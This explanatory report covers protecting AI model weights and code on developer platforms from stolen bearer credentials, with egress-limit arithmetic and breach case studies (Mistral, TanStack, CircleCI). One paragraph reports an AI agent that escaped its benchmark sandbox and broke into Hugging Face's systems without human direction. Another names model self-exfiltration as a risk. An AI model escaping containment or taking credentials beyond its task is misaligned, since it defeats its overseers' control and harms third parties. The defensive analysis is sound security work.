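# Protecting model weights and training code on outside developer platforms from stolen credentials

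## Background on developer platforms and credentials

In 2026, outsiders used stolen credentials to reach private code at several AI developers, including Meta and OpenAI. A credential is what a person or program presents to a computer service to prove it is allowed in, such as a password, a key file or a long random string. AI developers keep much of their code, and sometimes their model files, on developer platforms, which are services that other companies run for storing, sharing, building and publishing software. An employee's credential usually gives access to the platform from any computer on the internet, so a thief who copies it doesn't need to break into the systems of the AI developer or the platform company.

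According to Cybernews' *Personal data stolen from Meta's GitHub*, hackers used one employee's stolen credential to take software code that Meta kept on GitHub, the best-known code-hosting platform. A Meta spokesperson told reporters that no Meta product had a vulnerability and that nobody had breached the company's internal systems. Both statements can be true despite the theft, because the hackers used a stolen credential to take code from an outside platform.

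### What AI developers use the platforms for

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, keeps each project in a repository, a store of files together with the full history of changes to them. To work on a project, an engineer first clones the repository, which means copying it to her own machine. The clone includes every version of every file and folder, as GitHub's *About cloning a repository* explains, so it normally contains even files that colleagues deleted years ago. Reading the clone takes no credential, and the engineer's company cannot use GitHub to delete it. Engineers submit their edits as a pull request, a proposal that the project's owners can review before they merge it. Some companies keep most of their code in one very large repository, a monorepo, which does not isolate projects from one another the way separate repositories do, as Plumb (2026) noted in *Monorepos make coding agents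 more useful*.

Hugging Face does for models roughly what GitHub does for code. Developers use it to build, share and deploy models (Paganini, 2026, *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers*). Their repositories may hold data as well as model weights, the numbers a model learned in training, and the owner decides whether each repository is public or private. Together AI, a company that runs open models for paying customers, kept samples of its customers' prompts in a private Hugging Face repository. An intruder downloaded them with a credential from the company's public code on GitHub, as Faisal (2026) reported in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*.

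A package registry is a public catalogue of packages, which are ready-made components that other programs download and build on. The main registries in AI work are npm, for JavaScript, and PyPI, for Python. AI developers constantly download packages from these registries and also publish their own. For example, the French model developer Mistral publishes the libraries that customers' programs use to call its models. In May 2026, malicious versions of those libraries were available on both registries for roughly three hours, as Mistral (2026) disclosed in a security advisory. That is long enough to do harm, since in another case the security firm Wiz flagged a malicious update within minutes, yet many users already had it because their tools updated automatically, according to Jacobs (2026), in *Hackers breach GitHub and access 3,800 internal repositories now listed for sale*.

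The build pipeline sits between the repository and the registry, and it automatically tests, builds and publishes code. Engineers usually call it CI/CD, short for continuous integration and continuous deployment. GitHub's is called GitHub Actions. OpenAI uses GitHub Actions and mentioned it in a statement about Axios, a third-party code library that attackers had tampered with in March 2026 (OpenAI, 2026).

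Coding assistants are the newest of these outside services. In a program such as OpenAI's Codex, a language model reads a codebase and writes changes to it. An assistant that can see only a small part of the code is not much help, so companies have a reason to give it access to much more. Plumb warns that such agents' access can be broad and persistent.

### Where credentials arise in a working day

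Single sign-on (SSO) lets an employee open many services with one company login. An engineer who trains models at an AI company might enter her password, confirm on her phone, and then use the code host, the chat system and the cloud console without signing in again. This works because the login leaves a session credential in her browser, usually a cookie, which is a small piece of data that the browser attaches to every later request. The services accept this credential in place of a new login until the session ends. *Hackearon cuentas de OpenAI con ayuda de Claude*, an article from the Argentine news outlet C5N, likens the credential that a login generates to a key that identifies the user without revealing the password. The cookie is stored with the browser's files on her laptop and gives access to whatever she can open in that browser.

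Half an hour later she needs the code itself and turns to the command line, where engineers type instructions as text. GitHub's command-line tool sends her to the browser once to log in and then keeps a token, a string of characters that a program presents to a service in place of a password. According to GitHub's *gh auth login*, the manual page for this step, the tool puts the token in the operating system's credential store, or in a plain text file if it can't find or use one. On a laptop, the token usually goes into the credential store. AI engineers also use many rented servers, which often have no such store, and any program running under her account there can read the file. The token also gives broad access. The tool accepts an older-style token pasted in by hand only if it carries permissions over repositories, organisation membership and code snippets. She clones the repository,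 and her laptop now holds both the code and a token that can fetch more.

When a developer links a coding assistant to her GitHub account, the assistant becomes a connected app, a program that a user has allowed to act on a platform in their name, usually through a standard named OAuth. GitHub shows her what the app is requesting, and when she approves, GitHub issues the app its own token. The assistant's maker typically keeps this token on its own servers, so it need never be on her laptop. It continues to work after she closes the laptop, and she may well forget that it exists.

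Logging in to a service and granting it access are separate acts. GitLab, Vercel and other companies have begun to accept ChatGPT logins. OpenAI's help page, *Sign in with ChatGPT*, states that the login establishes identity and that any access to connected apps needs its own authorization. Users can link an assistant to Slack and email as well as to GitHub, as Plumb points out, and each link is another standing grant of access.

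In the afternoon she submits her change as a pull request, and the build pipeline starts. It runs without anyone there to log in, so it needs its own secrets. A secret is any password, key, token or signing certificate that a program needs. The pipeline may have a key to the company's cloud account, a token for publishing packages, and the certificates that phones and laptops use to check that an app is genuine. The platform stores these secrets and gives them to the pipeline each time it runs. Her account may not show them to her, but it lets her change the code that the pipeline runs, and a thief who takes over her account can often use that access to get the secrets.

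In November 2026, an attacker who had got into the GitHub account of an employee at the password manager company 1Password copied private source code, pushed malicious code to backend services and entered the CI/CD system. 1Password then replaced the infrastructure secrets it kept there. These details come from Help Net Security's *1Password breached through hijacked employee GitHub account, customer names and emails stolen* (2026). That same month, other attackers used 4,837 compromised GitHub accounts to open pull requests across 61,764 repositories in a campaign to steal cloud credentials through automated workflows, according to TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack*.

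If the tests pass, the pipeline uses a token to publish a package to a registry. Anyone else who holds that token can publish under the company's name. An attack in October 2026 involved most of these stages. It began with a leaked master key for LiteLLM, a tool that lets programs call many companies' models through one interface. Nobody had revoked (cancelled) the key. According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), the attackers used it to steal GitHub tokens and take over the release pipeline, which led to a malicious package on PyPI that itself steals credentials.

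### Two-factor login and what comes after it

Two-factor login asks for a second proof besides the password, typically a code from a phone or a touch on a small hardware key. It works well against a thief who has only the password. But the engineer gives this proof only once, at login. The service then issues a session credential, such as a cookie, and for the rest of the session it mostly checks that each request carries a valid one. Asking for the second proof every time would be unworkable, because a browser may send hundreds of requests to load a few pages. A thief who copies the cookie after login can therefore usually get in without the password or the second proof. The security researchers who reached OpenAI's internal code in 2026 got past the login screens this way, using session tokens from a forum server, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools*.

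An attacker who steals a command-line token or a connected app's grant can also use it without passing a second-factor check. Pipeline secrets may never have been protected by a second factor, because pipelines run automatically, often with nobody present to complete the check.

A service can make stolen credentials less useful by asking for the second factor again before a sensitive step, or by issuing tokens that, unlike ordinary session cookies, don't work alone. Either measure makes the service less convenient to use. Help Net Security reported that the 1Password attacker also copied tokens from invitation and account recovery emails. Those tokens were useless alone, because whoever used one also had to log in through SSO or type in a code of six digits. The company now uses codes of ten letters and digits, which raises the number of possible codes from a million to over a quadrillion.

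### Who steals credentials, and what they want

Criminals will take money from either a buyer or the victim. TeamPCP, a group behind several of the year's thefts, advertised GitHub's own internal code on a cybercrime forum and threatened to leak it free if no buyer came forward, as Jacobs reported. The group asked about $25,000 for 450 repositories from Mistral, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. Compromised accounts like the one at OpenAI sell for about $800, according to Inc. Russia, which cited the security firm ThreatDown. These prices reflect what a criminal hopes to get from a quick sale, so they are a poor guide to what the code would be worth to a competitor.

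Automated malware does much of the stealing. TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud, for example, is a worm, malware that spreads by itself. OSV's *MAL-2026-3608* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes how the worm steals credentials and then copies itself into every package it can reach. Its makers want as many working credentials as they can get, and they can work out later whose they are. Jacobs lists what is usually stolen from a developer's machine: personal access tokens, keys for online services, key files that give access to remote servers, and cloud credentials.

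In May 2026 the worm reached two employees' devices at OpenAI. It took a limited amount of credential material from internal repositories and no other code, the company reported in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). An AI developer can fall victim to this kind of theft without being singled out. Meta's investigation found no evidence that the thieves had specifically targeted its data, according to Cybernews.

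States may want strategic technology, intelligence or revenue, and they can wait for it. The Indian Express (2026) reported that the attack on Axios came from actors believed to have links to North Korea, and attributions of this kind are normally hedged in this way. A government that had copied a laboratory's training code would have little reason to advertise it on a forum, so criminals' share of all cases is probably smaller than their share of the known ones.

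An insider, meaning an employee or a contractor, may want a job at a competitor, a payment or revenge. Insiders already hold credentials, so they do not have to steal them, and their copying can look much like normal work on the platform.

In July 2026, a different kind of intruder, an autonomous AI agent, broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. It collected cloud and cluster credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The model behind the agent was one of OpenAI's, though Hugging Face did not know that at the time. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) reports that the model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, during a cybersecurity benchmark, and that no human directed the attack. Hugging Face's log of the agent's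 actions contains more than 17,000 events.

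## How protecting weights differs from protecting code

The thieves in the cases above mostly took code, credentials and data. Model weights need a different defence because they are far larger than code, far fewer people need to open them, and a stolen copy gives the thief something different.

Only a few people need direct access to a model's weight files, for example to move a newly trained model onto the machines that serve it. Those machines load the files into memory, and customers and most employees use the model by sending it requests, which doesn't require access to the files. People read and edit code directly, however. Hundreds may edit it on an ordinary day, and many of them keep a full copy on their laptops.

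Someone who steals weights can run the model as soon as they have the hardware. A one-terabyte model would fill the memory of at least 13 accelerator chips with 80 gigabytes each, and renting that many is expensive but possible. The thief learns little about how the developer trained the model, but doesn't need to know that to use it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company's main concern is that a stolen model runs on outside hardware without the developer's monitoring and safeguards, so a user could question it at length about, say, building a weapon. The developer can't recall or patch the stolen copy.

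A thief who steals training code still needs data, chips and time to turn it into a model. But a competitor can learn from the code which methods worked, and an attacker can learn how the company's systems fit together. Even a partial copy is useful, because a tenth of a company's repositories still contains complete, readable projects. A model normally won't run with only a tenth of its weights.

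A developer can keep the two apart. OpenAI's monorepo, for instance, reportedly held no weights when outside researchers reached it in 2026.

### The arithmetic of size

A model's size on disk is its number of parameters (the individual weights) multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. One trillion parameters at one byte each take up 10¹² bytes, or 1 TB. Developers often use two bytes per parameter, which doubles the size to 2 TB. Compressing each parameter to half a byte reduces the size to 0.5 TB with some loss of quality, and a thief with enough access could do this before copying the weights.

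An egress limit caps how much data can leave a network in a given time. The time a theft takes is the size of the files divided by the permitted rate. Suppose a developer wants the theft of 1 TB of weights to take 100 days. The limit would have to be 10 GB a day, or about 0.93 megabits per second. At that rate, 5 GB of code could be stolen in 12 hours.

| What leaves | Size | Time at 0.93 Mbit/s | Time at 1,000 Mbit/s |
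|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, 1 trillion parameters at 1 byte | 1 TB | 100 days | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Weights, 1 billion parameters at 4 bytes | 4 GB | 9.6 hours | 32 seconds |
| 450 code repositories | 5 GB | 12 hours | 40 seconds |
| One repository of average size among the 450 | 11 MB | 96 seconds | 0.1 seconds |

Tightening the limit isn't a practical way to protect the code. At any given transfer rate, 1 TB of weights takes 200 times as long to leave as 5 GB of code. The developer would need a limit of about 4,600 bits per second to make 5 GB take 100 days to leave, which is roughly a twelfth of the speed of a late-1990s dial-up modem. At that speed, an engineer would wait more than five hours to clone one average repository across the boundary.

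### Why egress limits work for weights and not for code

The argument that an egress limit stops theft rests on four premises:

1. Every copy of the files sits inside a network whose outgoing traffic the developer controls.
2. The files are so large that sending them out at the permitted rate takes a very long time.
3. Ordinary work sends little data out, so the developer can afford to keep the rate low.
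4. Someone notices the transfer and stops it before the thief has enough to be useful.

If all four are true, a thief cannot get a usable copy out over the network. (He might still carry out a disk.)

For weights on the developer's own servers, the first two premises can hold, and the table shows how much room the second one gives. The third is harder to meet because the serving machines have to send replies to customers. A rate of 0.93 Mbit/s carries about 116,000 characters of plain text a second, and a popular service sends far more than that in total. Its developer therefore has to apply the limit to small groups of machines, or let the replies through and check them in some other way, since an intruder could disguise pieces of the weights as replies. The fourth premise depends on someone watching for a leak. A hundred days is plenty of time to notice a steady one, and a thief caught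 on day 30 would have 30% of the model.

None of the four premises holds for code. Copies sit on laptops and on the developer platform, outside any network the company controls. The files are small, and engineers fetch and send them all day. Even if the company cuts a thief off after ten minutes, he may already have the project he wanted.

Uploading weights to an outside host such as Hugging Face removes the first premise, though the files are as large as before. A thief with a valid token can download them directly from the host, so the traffic never crosses the developer's network. The host also has an incentive to make large downloads fast, because its customers want them. On a connection of 1,000 Mbit/s, the 1 TB that would have taken 100 days to leave the developer's servers downloads in a little over two hours. The host could cap downloads from private repositories, but the protection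 would then depend on the host's settings.

### What Anthropic has published about its controls

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under a stricter set of rules it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its protections included more than 100 security controls, many of which follow the practice of other security-conscious organisations. In the announcement, Anthropic singled out egress limits, which restrict how fast data can leave its network, as the control most particular to weights. The limits were preliminary, and the company did not disclose the rate. It expected the rate to become low enough in time to make stealing weights undetected very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise broken deep into its systems. Setting the limits also forced staff to find out what data was leaving the network, which helped them detect other problems.

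The second control is two-person approval, which Anthropic calls two-party control. An employee who needs access to the weights logs in with a physical security key and writes down a reason. A second person must approve the request when the employee makes it, so a thief who takes over one employee's account still needs a colleague to agree. The permission expires automatically after a limited period.

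Two-person approval is workable for weights because people seldom need the raw files. For code, an engineering department of 500 people who each fetch code ten times a day would generate 5,000 requests daily, and the approvers would soon be clicking yes without reading. Code already has a second-person check in pull request review, but that controls what goes into the repository. For its most sensitive repositories, Anthropic added further reviews, cryptographically signed changes and named owners for critical parts. These measures all make tampering harder, but they don't stop someone with read access from cloning the repository.

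Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* describes the company's weights as "multi-terabyte". Moving three terabytes out would take 300 days under the limit worked out above. The report also lists two controls relevant to outside platforms. One blocks anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's security perimeter, which supports the first premise of the argument. The other rejects sensitive operations that come from outside approved networks, even with a valid credential, so a thief can't use a stolen token to perform them from their own computers. An ordinary code platform that accepts a token from anywhere on the internet has no comparable control.

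Anthropic says these ASL-3 controls are not meant to stop state programmes that specifically target the company, a small number of criminal groups with similar resources, or "sophisticated insiders". It defines sophisticated insiders as those who have standing access to the systems that process weights or can request temporary access. The standard therefore does not cover threats from the employees who use the two-person system. The system probably still deters some of them, since a colleague sees every request, but Anthropic does not promise that it will.

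Cloud companies raise another difficulty, because customers can reach Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as directly from Anthropic. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* notes that Anthropic has promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams, and argues that this must include teams at those three firms. An Anthropic employee replied that, as far as they knew, the protection did extend to staff at partner companies who have physical access to the machines but no permission to see the weights. Anthropic requires partners to have equivalent controls, including approval for access and logs of it. Outsiders can't settle the dispute because the deciding details are not public. When a developer rents much of its computing, "the developer's own servers" can include machines that belong to other companies.

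Two-person approval was still in place in July 2026, when Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* listed it alongside multifactor login and a separate check of each user's access. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August also lists weight security as one barrier against misbehaviour by the company's own models, which might try to copy themselves out of its systems.

The next step could be an air gap, meaning a network with no outside connection. In 2025 Anthropic thought that weights might eventually have to be kept on such networks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* records what has happened since. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By 19 October it had built prototype environments to measure how much they would slow its work, though without matching physical security. It planned to run some serving systems in isolated environments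 soon. It had also built a prototype that checks whether a reply came from a particular set of weights. Anthropic presents this as a way to be sure that nobody has altered the replies, but the check should also make it harder to smuggle out weights disguised as replies. A broader hardening of its internal systems has a target date of 1 July 2027.

### The Mistral case

The 5 GB of code in the table is what thieves said they had taken from Mistral in May 2026. The theft followed an attack on TanStack, a third-party package that spread the Mini Shai-Hulud worm. Malicious versions of Mistral's client libraries appeared on the night of 11 May. Mistral published its advisory, MAI-2026-002, the next day, rated the incident as high severity, and closed its investigation on 14 May. It found that an affected developer device was involved and that the attack had no impact on its infrastructure.

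The malicious code in the npm versions failed because it depended on a file that didn't exist. The PyPI version ran on Linux machines as soon as a program loaded the library, and it collected credentials. According to GitLab's *Malicious dropper in mistralai 2.4.6 PyPI package* (2026), the upload bypassed Mistral's normal release pipeline, and the library's repository has no commit or release run for that version. Whoever uploaded it presumably held a credential that could publish packages without the pipeline.

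Mistral's advisory covers the packages, but the news about its repositories came from the thieves, TeamPCP. According to TechRadar, TeamPCP advertised them as internal code for training, tuning, testing and serving models. It promised to sell to only one buyer, invited Mistral to be that buyer, and threatened to release everything free within a week if nobody paid. The French technology site Clubic listed some of the archive names in the advertisement, including "mistral-inference-internal", "mistral-finetune-internal", "chatbot-security-evaluation" and "pfizer-rfp-2025". The last looks like a bid for work from the drug company Pfizer, though nothing suggests that the thieves broke into Pfizer's own systems.

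The thieves also said that they had to hurry to clone the repositories before Mistral noticed and revoked the keys. They may not have needed long, since downloading 5 GB over an ordinary office connection of 100 Mbit/s takes less than seven minutes.

A Mistral spokesperson confirmed to French newspapers that attackers had briefly compromised a code management system on 12 May, and said they had reached only non-critical repositories. The company also told reporters that the affected data was not part of its core code, and that its hosted services, user data, and research and testing environments were safe. The figures of 450 repositories and 5 GB come only from the sellers, who have a reason to exaggerate.

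Outsiders cannot easily judge whether Mistral's description, "non-critical", is fair. The archive names suggest work central to Mistral, but a name is weak evidence of what a repository holds. The sample the attackers sent to the company contained code for managing customers, API subscriptions, billing figures and data exports, which fits Mistral's description better than the advertisement's. Losing that code would still be unpleasant, and a file about a bid to a large customer might do commercial harm even if it contained no model code.

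The 5 GB of stolen data could hold at most 5 billion parameters at one byte each, so it could not have included the full weights of a large model, whatever the archives were called.

The code was offered for sale again on 17 September, in a forum advertisement headed "Selling mistral.ai Source Code". Baba Aissa (2026), in *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source*, reported the advertisement and the company's denial that anyone had got into its systems. A few days later Amir (2026), in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*, noted that the code on offer looked much like the May leak. Australian police had already arrested two men aged 21 and 23 on 26 August as alleged core members of TeamPCP, according to Mon Guide Finance's *Mistral AI et la Commission européenne parmi les victimes de TeamPCP* (2026). The September seller might have been another member, an earlier buyer, or somebody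 else who had obtained a copy. A buyer cannot enforce a seller's promise to sell stolen files only once.

Mistral can tell a resale from a new breach by looking for anything in the seller's files that did not exist on 12 May. Git, the system that keeps the history of most repositories, gives every saved change an identifier computed from the content of the change and everything before it. A seller could easily fake the dates inside the files, but could not make up an identifier that matches a change Mistral's engineers saved in, say, August. One such match would prove that somebody had access after the first theft.

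The reverse result proves less. If the newest change in every sample dates from 12 May or earlier, that fits a resale, but a new intruder might be showing only old material. Mistral would therefore also want to check its access logs for the summer. Only Mistral can run the test properly, because outsiders don't have its private history to compare with. Its denial is plausible on the public evidence, but it comes from an interested party.

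### When weights have leaked

Small models lack the protection that size gives large ones. In October 2022 NovelAI, a company that sells AI story-writing and image generation, announced that an intruder had breached its GitHub account and secondary repositories. Its statement mentioned proprietary software and source code, but the files that then circulated on file-sharing networks also included its image models. Hobbyists could run image models of that generation on a home graphics card. The models had around a billion parameters, so at four bytes per parameter one takes up about 4 GB, less than the code TeamPCP claimed to have taken from Mistral.

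Few public cases resemble NovelAI's. No leading AI developer appears to have announced that someone stole an unreleased model's weights from its private repository on a model host. The best-known leaks came through people who were allowed to have the files. In early 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them for anyone to download. In January 2024 a compressed version of a Mistral model appeared on Hugging Face, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. An egress limit on the developer's network would not have stopped either leak, because the developer had already handed over the files.

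The short list of publicly known thefts is only mildly reassuring. A download leaves the original in place, so a developer may not know about a theft, and one that does know may prefer not to announce it.

### A rule for outside platforms

A developer that puts a file on an outside platform has to assume that someone could steal a complete copy within hours and that nobody could get it back. This suggests that a file may go on the platform if the developer could tolerate the theft of a complete copy today, or if the file is useless without something kept elsewhere. The weights of an unreleased frontier model don't meet this test unless the developer encrypts them and keeps the key off the platform. Most product code does, because its theft would harm the developer but not ruin it. A few repositories that describe unpublished training methods probably don't, and belong on a server the developer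 controls, even though they are only text.

The rule's answer is less obvious for adapters, which are small files of extra numbers that change how a base model behaves. In LoRA, a common method, the developer leaves a large matrix in the base model unchanged and trains two thin matrices, whose product the software adds to the large one. A matrix of 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns holds about 67 million numbers. An adapter of rank 16, whose thin matrices are each 16 numbers wide, stores 2 × 8,192 × 16 = 262,144 numbers for it, or about 0.4%. At that ratio, the adapter for a model of a trillion parameters is about 4 GB at one byte per number, no larger than the code a thief might take. Its size doesn't protect it, so whether to upload it depends on the base model. If the base model is public, a thief who copies the adapter has the whole tuned model, so the developer should upload the adapter only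 if it could accept losing that model. If the base model is secret and stays on the developer's servers, the developer may upload the adapter, because it won't run without the base model.

A checkpoint is a snapshot that the developer saves during training so that a crash doesn't waste weeks of work. It contains the weights and often the training software's working state. Adam, a widely used training method, stores two extra numbers for every parameter. At four bytes per number, a checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model takes up 12 TB. Stealing it would take more than three years through an egress limit of 0.93 Mbit/s, but could take only 27 hours from an outside host at 1,000 Mbit/s. The thief could then continue the training. A checkpoint from before safety training may also answer dangerous requests that the finished model would refuse. Even early checkpoints of a valuable model therefore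 fail the rule, while those from a small experiment usually pass.

Evaluation data, the questions and answers that a developer uses to test its models, is small and many people need it, so in practice protecting it is like protecting code. If it leaks, the questions may end up in other models' training data, and a high score on them then means little. For most tests, the developer can accept the loss and write new questions. But a set of expert answers about making biological weapons should stay on the developer's own servers with the weights, because anyone who obtained it could use it without a model.

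## Bearer credentials and why a copied token works

Code on an outside platform is only as safe as the credentials that give access to it, and most of these are bearer credentials, which work for anyone who has a copy. The name recalls bearer bonds, which pay whoever presents the paper. A token is easier to copy than a bond, and its theft is harder to notice because the owner still has the original.

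A password also works for anyone who knows it, but it only starts a login, and the service can still ask for a second factor. The service normally doesn't ask for one when it receives a session cookie or token. The second factor is hard to reuse. A six-digit code from a phone app typically expires within about a minute, and a hardware security key signs a fresh challenge each time, so a copied response won't work for another login. A bound credential is a cookie or token that works only together with a secret key on a particular device. A thief can still copy it, but the copy won't work on another computer.

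Many engineers fetch code over SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote machines. Most engineers keep their private SSH key in an ordinary file, and a thief who copies the file can use the key unless a passphrase protects it. The key is easy to mistake for a bound credential because the login never sends it over the network.

| Credential | What a thief needs | Does it work from another computer? |
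|---|---|---|
| Password | The password | Only if the login asks for nothing else |
| Code from a phone app | A current code and the password | Yes, but only briefly |
| Session cookie or ordinary token | A copy of the string | Yes, until it expires or someone revokes it |
| SSH key in a file | A copy of the file, and any passphrase | Yes, until someone removes the key from the account |
| Credential bound to a key in hardware | The device, or control of it | No |

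### What the server checks

Suppose an engineer has a token that lets her read a private repository, and a thief has copied it. The messages go like this:

1. Her laptop sends the code host a request for the repository's files. The token is in a line at the top of the request, after the word "Bearer".
2. The host looks the token up. It checks that the token exists, that it has not expired, that nobody has revoked it, and that it covers this repository.
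3. The token passes all four checks, and the host sends the files.
4. The thief's computer, in another country, sends the same request with the same token.
5. The host makes the same four checks, gets the same results and sends the files again.

The host's log now has two downloads under the engineer's name. None of the four checks concerns who is sending the request, so doing them more carefully would not help.

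The thief's request comes from a different network address than the owner's, and a host can treat an unfamiliar address as suspicious. But the address is weak evidence, because engineers travel, build pipelines run on rented machines whose addresses change, and a thief can rent an address in the victim's city. Encryption stops an eavesdropper from reading the token on its way to the host, but it doesn't stop a thief who took the token from a laptop, because he can open his own encrypted connection.

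### CircleCI in December 2022

CircleCI runs build pipelines for other companies and stores the secrets those pipelines need. On 16 December 2022, malware got onto the laptop of one of its engineers, and the antivirus software missed it. The engineer had logged in through SSO with a second factor, as the company wanted. According to CircleCI's incident report, the malware copied the session cookie from that login, and the intruder used it to impersonate the engineer from a remote location.

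The engineer's regular duties included generating access tokens for production systems, so an intruder with the stolen cookie could create new credentials. The intruder looked around on 19 December and copied data on the 22nd, including customers' tokens and keys. CircleCI had encrypted the data on disk, but the intruder also took encryption keys from a running program, which may have made the data readable.

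A customer noticed suspicious activity involving its GitHub access before CircleCI did, and reported it on 29 December. CircleCI shut off the engineer's access on 4 January, 19 days after the malware arrived and 13 days after the thief took the data. Fewer than five customers had reported break-ins at other services by the time of the report, but CircleCI could not see where else the thief had used the stolen tokens.

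CircleCI afterwards added another authentication step for the few employees who kept production access, to stop an intruder who has stolen a session that already passed two-factor authentication.

### The TanStack attack of 11 May 2026

CircleCI also advised its customers to stop storing long-lived credentials in pipelines and to use OpenID Connect (OIDC) tokens where they could. With OIDC, the build platform gives each running job a short-lived token that identifies its repository and workflow. In what is called trusted publishing, a package registry accepts this token in place of a stored publishing token. TanStack, an open-source project whose packages help developers build websites, published to npm this way. One of its packages gets more than 12 million downloads a week, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*.

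The arrangement leaves no stored token for a thief to find. But an OIDC token is still a bearer credential until it expires, and the attackers took one from a running job. TanStack's *Postmortem* gives the sequence of events, with times in UTC.

On the morning of 11 May, someone opened a pull request from an outside account. One of the project's automated checks ran the pull request's code before anyone had reviewed it, in a setting meant for trusted code. The code put altered files into a cache, a store of downloaded components that pipeline jobs share to save time. Whoever wrote the check had tried to limit it to read-only permissions, but those permissions don't restrict writing to the cache. At 11:31 the attacker changed the pull request to make it look empty, then closed it.

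The altered files sat in the cache for nearly eight hours. At 19:15 a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, which started the release job. The job loaded the cache and ran the attacker's code, which took the OIDC token from the machine's memory and published packages directly to npm. Another merge a minute later set off a second round. Between 19:20 and 19:26 the attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, two of each.

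TanStack stresses that nobody stole an npm token, which is true of stored tokens. It had no alert of its own for the attack. An outside researcher posted an analysis at about 19:50, and TanStack considers itself lucky that this came so soon. Both release jobs failed because the malicious code had broken the project's tests, and a more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for hours. A failed release job should not publish anything, so a simple alarm for that would have caught the attack even sooner.

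The malicious code was the worm Mini Shai-Hulud, which had hit packages related to the software company SAP in April. It ran as soon as a developer or a pipeline installed one of the affected versions, and it collected cloud keys, npm credentials, SSH private keys and GitHub tokens, including those that GitHub's command-line tool stores. It then looked up other packages the victim maintained and republished them with itself inside. The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) adds that the worm could attach itself to the coding assistant Claude Code and to Microsoft's code editor, so that it ran again whenever the developer opened them.

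The security firm Wiz found, according to Infosecurity Magazine, that on developers' machines the worm checked with GitHub every 60 seconds and could try to delete the user's files if someone had revoked a token it was monitoring. It stopped by itself after 24 hours. A company that finds the worm should therefore shut the machine down first, then immediately revoke the tokens from another machine.

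Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was among the companies affected downstream. According to its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), the intrusion was confined to the company's GitHub environment, with no unauthorised access to customers' production systems. That would be less reassuring for a company whose main asset is its code.

### Why valid proof of origin did not help

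All 84 malicious versions carried valid provenance, a signed record of where and how a package was built. The record accurately named TanStack's repository and release workflow, because the packages came out of that workflow. A user who checked it would have found nothing wrong.

npm's *Generating provenance statements*, the registry's own documentation, warns that provenance does not guarantee a package free of malicious code. It links the package to its source and build instructions so that developers can inspect them. In this case inspection would not have revealed much, since the malicious files had come from the cache and the main branch of the source code was clean.

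Provenance from npm meets only Build Level 2 of SLSA, a standard for software build security. SLSA (2026) pointed this out after many news reports said the packages had Level 3 provenance, which made the failure sound worse than it was. At Level 2, a hosted build platform signs the provenance record. Level 3 adds isolation, so that one build can't plant files in a cache that another will use, and no build can reach the signing key. The attack depended on TanStack's pipeline lacking this isolation.

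SLSA argues that a Level 3 platform would have blocked this route. That seems right, though the organisation is defending its own standard. It also concedes that malicious code that enters a trusted build some other way will still get a valid record. A stronger check is for someone else to build the same source on separate machines and compare the results. For projects with reproducible builds, where the same source always produces the same files, the poisoned packages would not have matched the rebuilt ones.

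Provenance does work against an impostor who has no access to the real pipeline. No release run produced the malicious Mistral package on PyPI, so a customer who required a provenance record from Mistral's pipeline could have rejected it, provided that Mistral's normal releases carried one. But the TanStack problem has recurred. On 28 August, Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported ten malicious versions of another package, all with valid provenance.

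### TeamPCP

Wiz attributed the May attack to TeamPCP with high confidence. *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026) quotes *Wired* to explain the group's circular method. Its malware gets into a tool that programmers use, steals the credentials of people who write other tools, and then gets into those tools too. Bearer credentials make this cycle easy to repeat because each token works for the thieves as soon as they have it.

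Australian police and the FBI opened parallel investigations in April 2026. Martin (2026) reports in *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* that the two men arrested in August face 14 charges between them, and that police allege they were "principal participants" whom the syndicate paid in cryptocurrency. Police estimate that the malicious code potentially compromised more than 1,000 organisations and enabled the theft of over 500,000 credentials and at least 300 GB of data. That averages around 500 credentials and 300 MB per organisation, and the full 300 GB is less than a third of the size of a one-terabyte model. These amounts fit a group collecting keys and code better than one collecting model weights.

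ramimac.me's *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement* (2026), an unofficial transcript of the press conference, has more on how far the case had got. Officers had seized 100 terabytes of data from one address and had not finished going through it. An FBI official called one of the men the group's alleged leader. When a reporter asked the Australian commander about this, he answered only that police would allege both were members. The arrests were the first in the investigation, and he did not rule out others.

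Researchers disagree about how much of the worm is TeamPCP's own work. Krebs links the group to the original Shai-Hulud worm, which spread through npm in September 2025. Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (2026) reports that Charlie Eriksen of the security firm Aikido sees no indication of that link and says TeamPCP cloned the worm. He regards the group as unsophisticated but quick to use published exploits and research. TanStack's findings support him on the group's use of published work, because the script that took the OIDC token was a word-for-word copy of one from a 2025 attack, including the comment crediting its source.

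The arrests may not do much to stop the worm. According to Krebs, the source code of its third version appeared online in May, so anyone can adapt it. The ten malicious versions that Socket reported came two days after the arrests and could be the work of remaining members or strangers.

### How binding works

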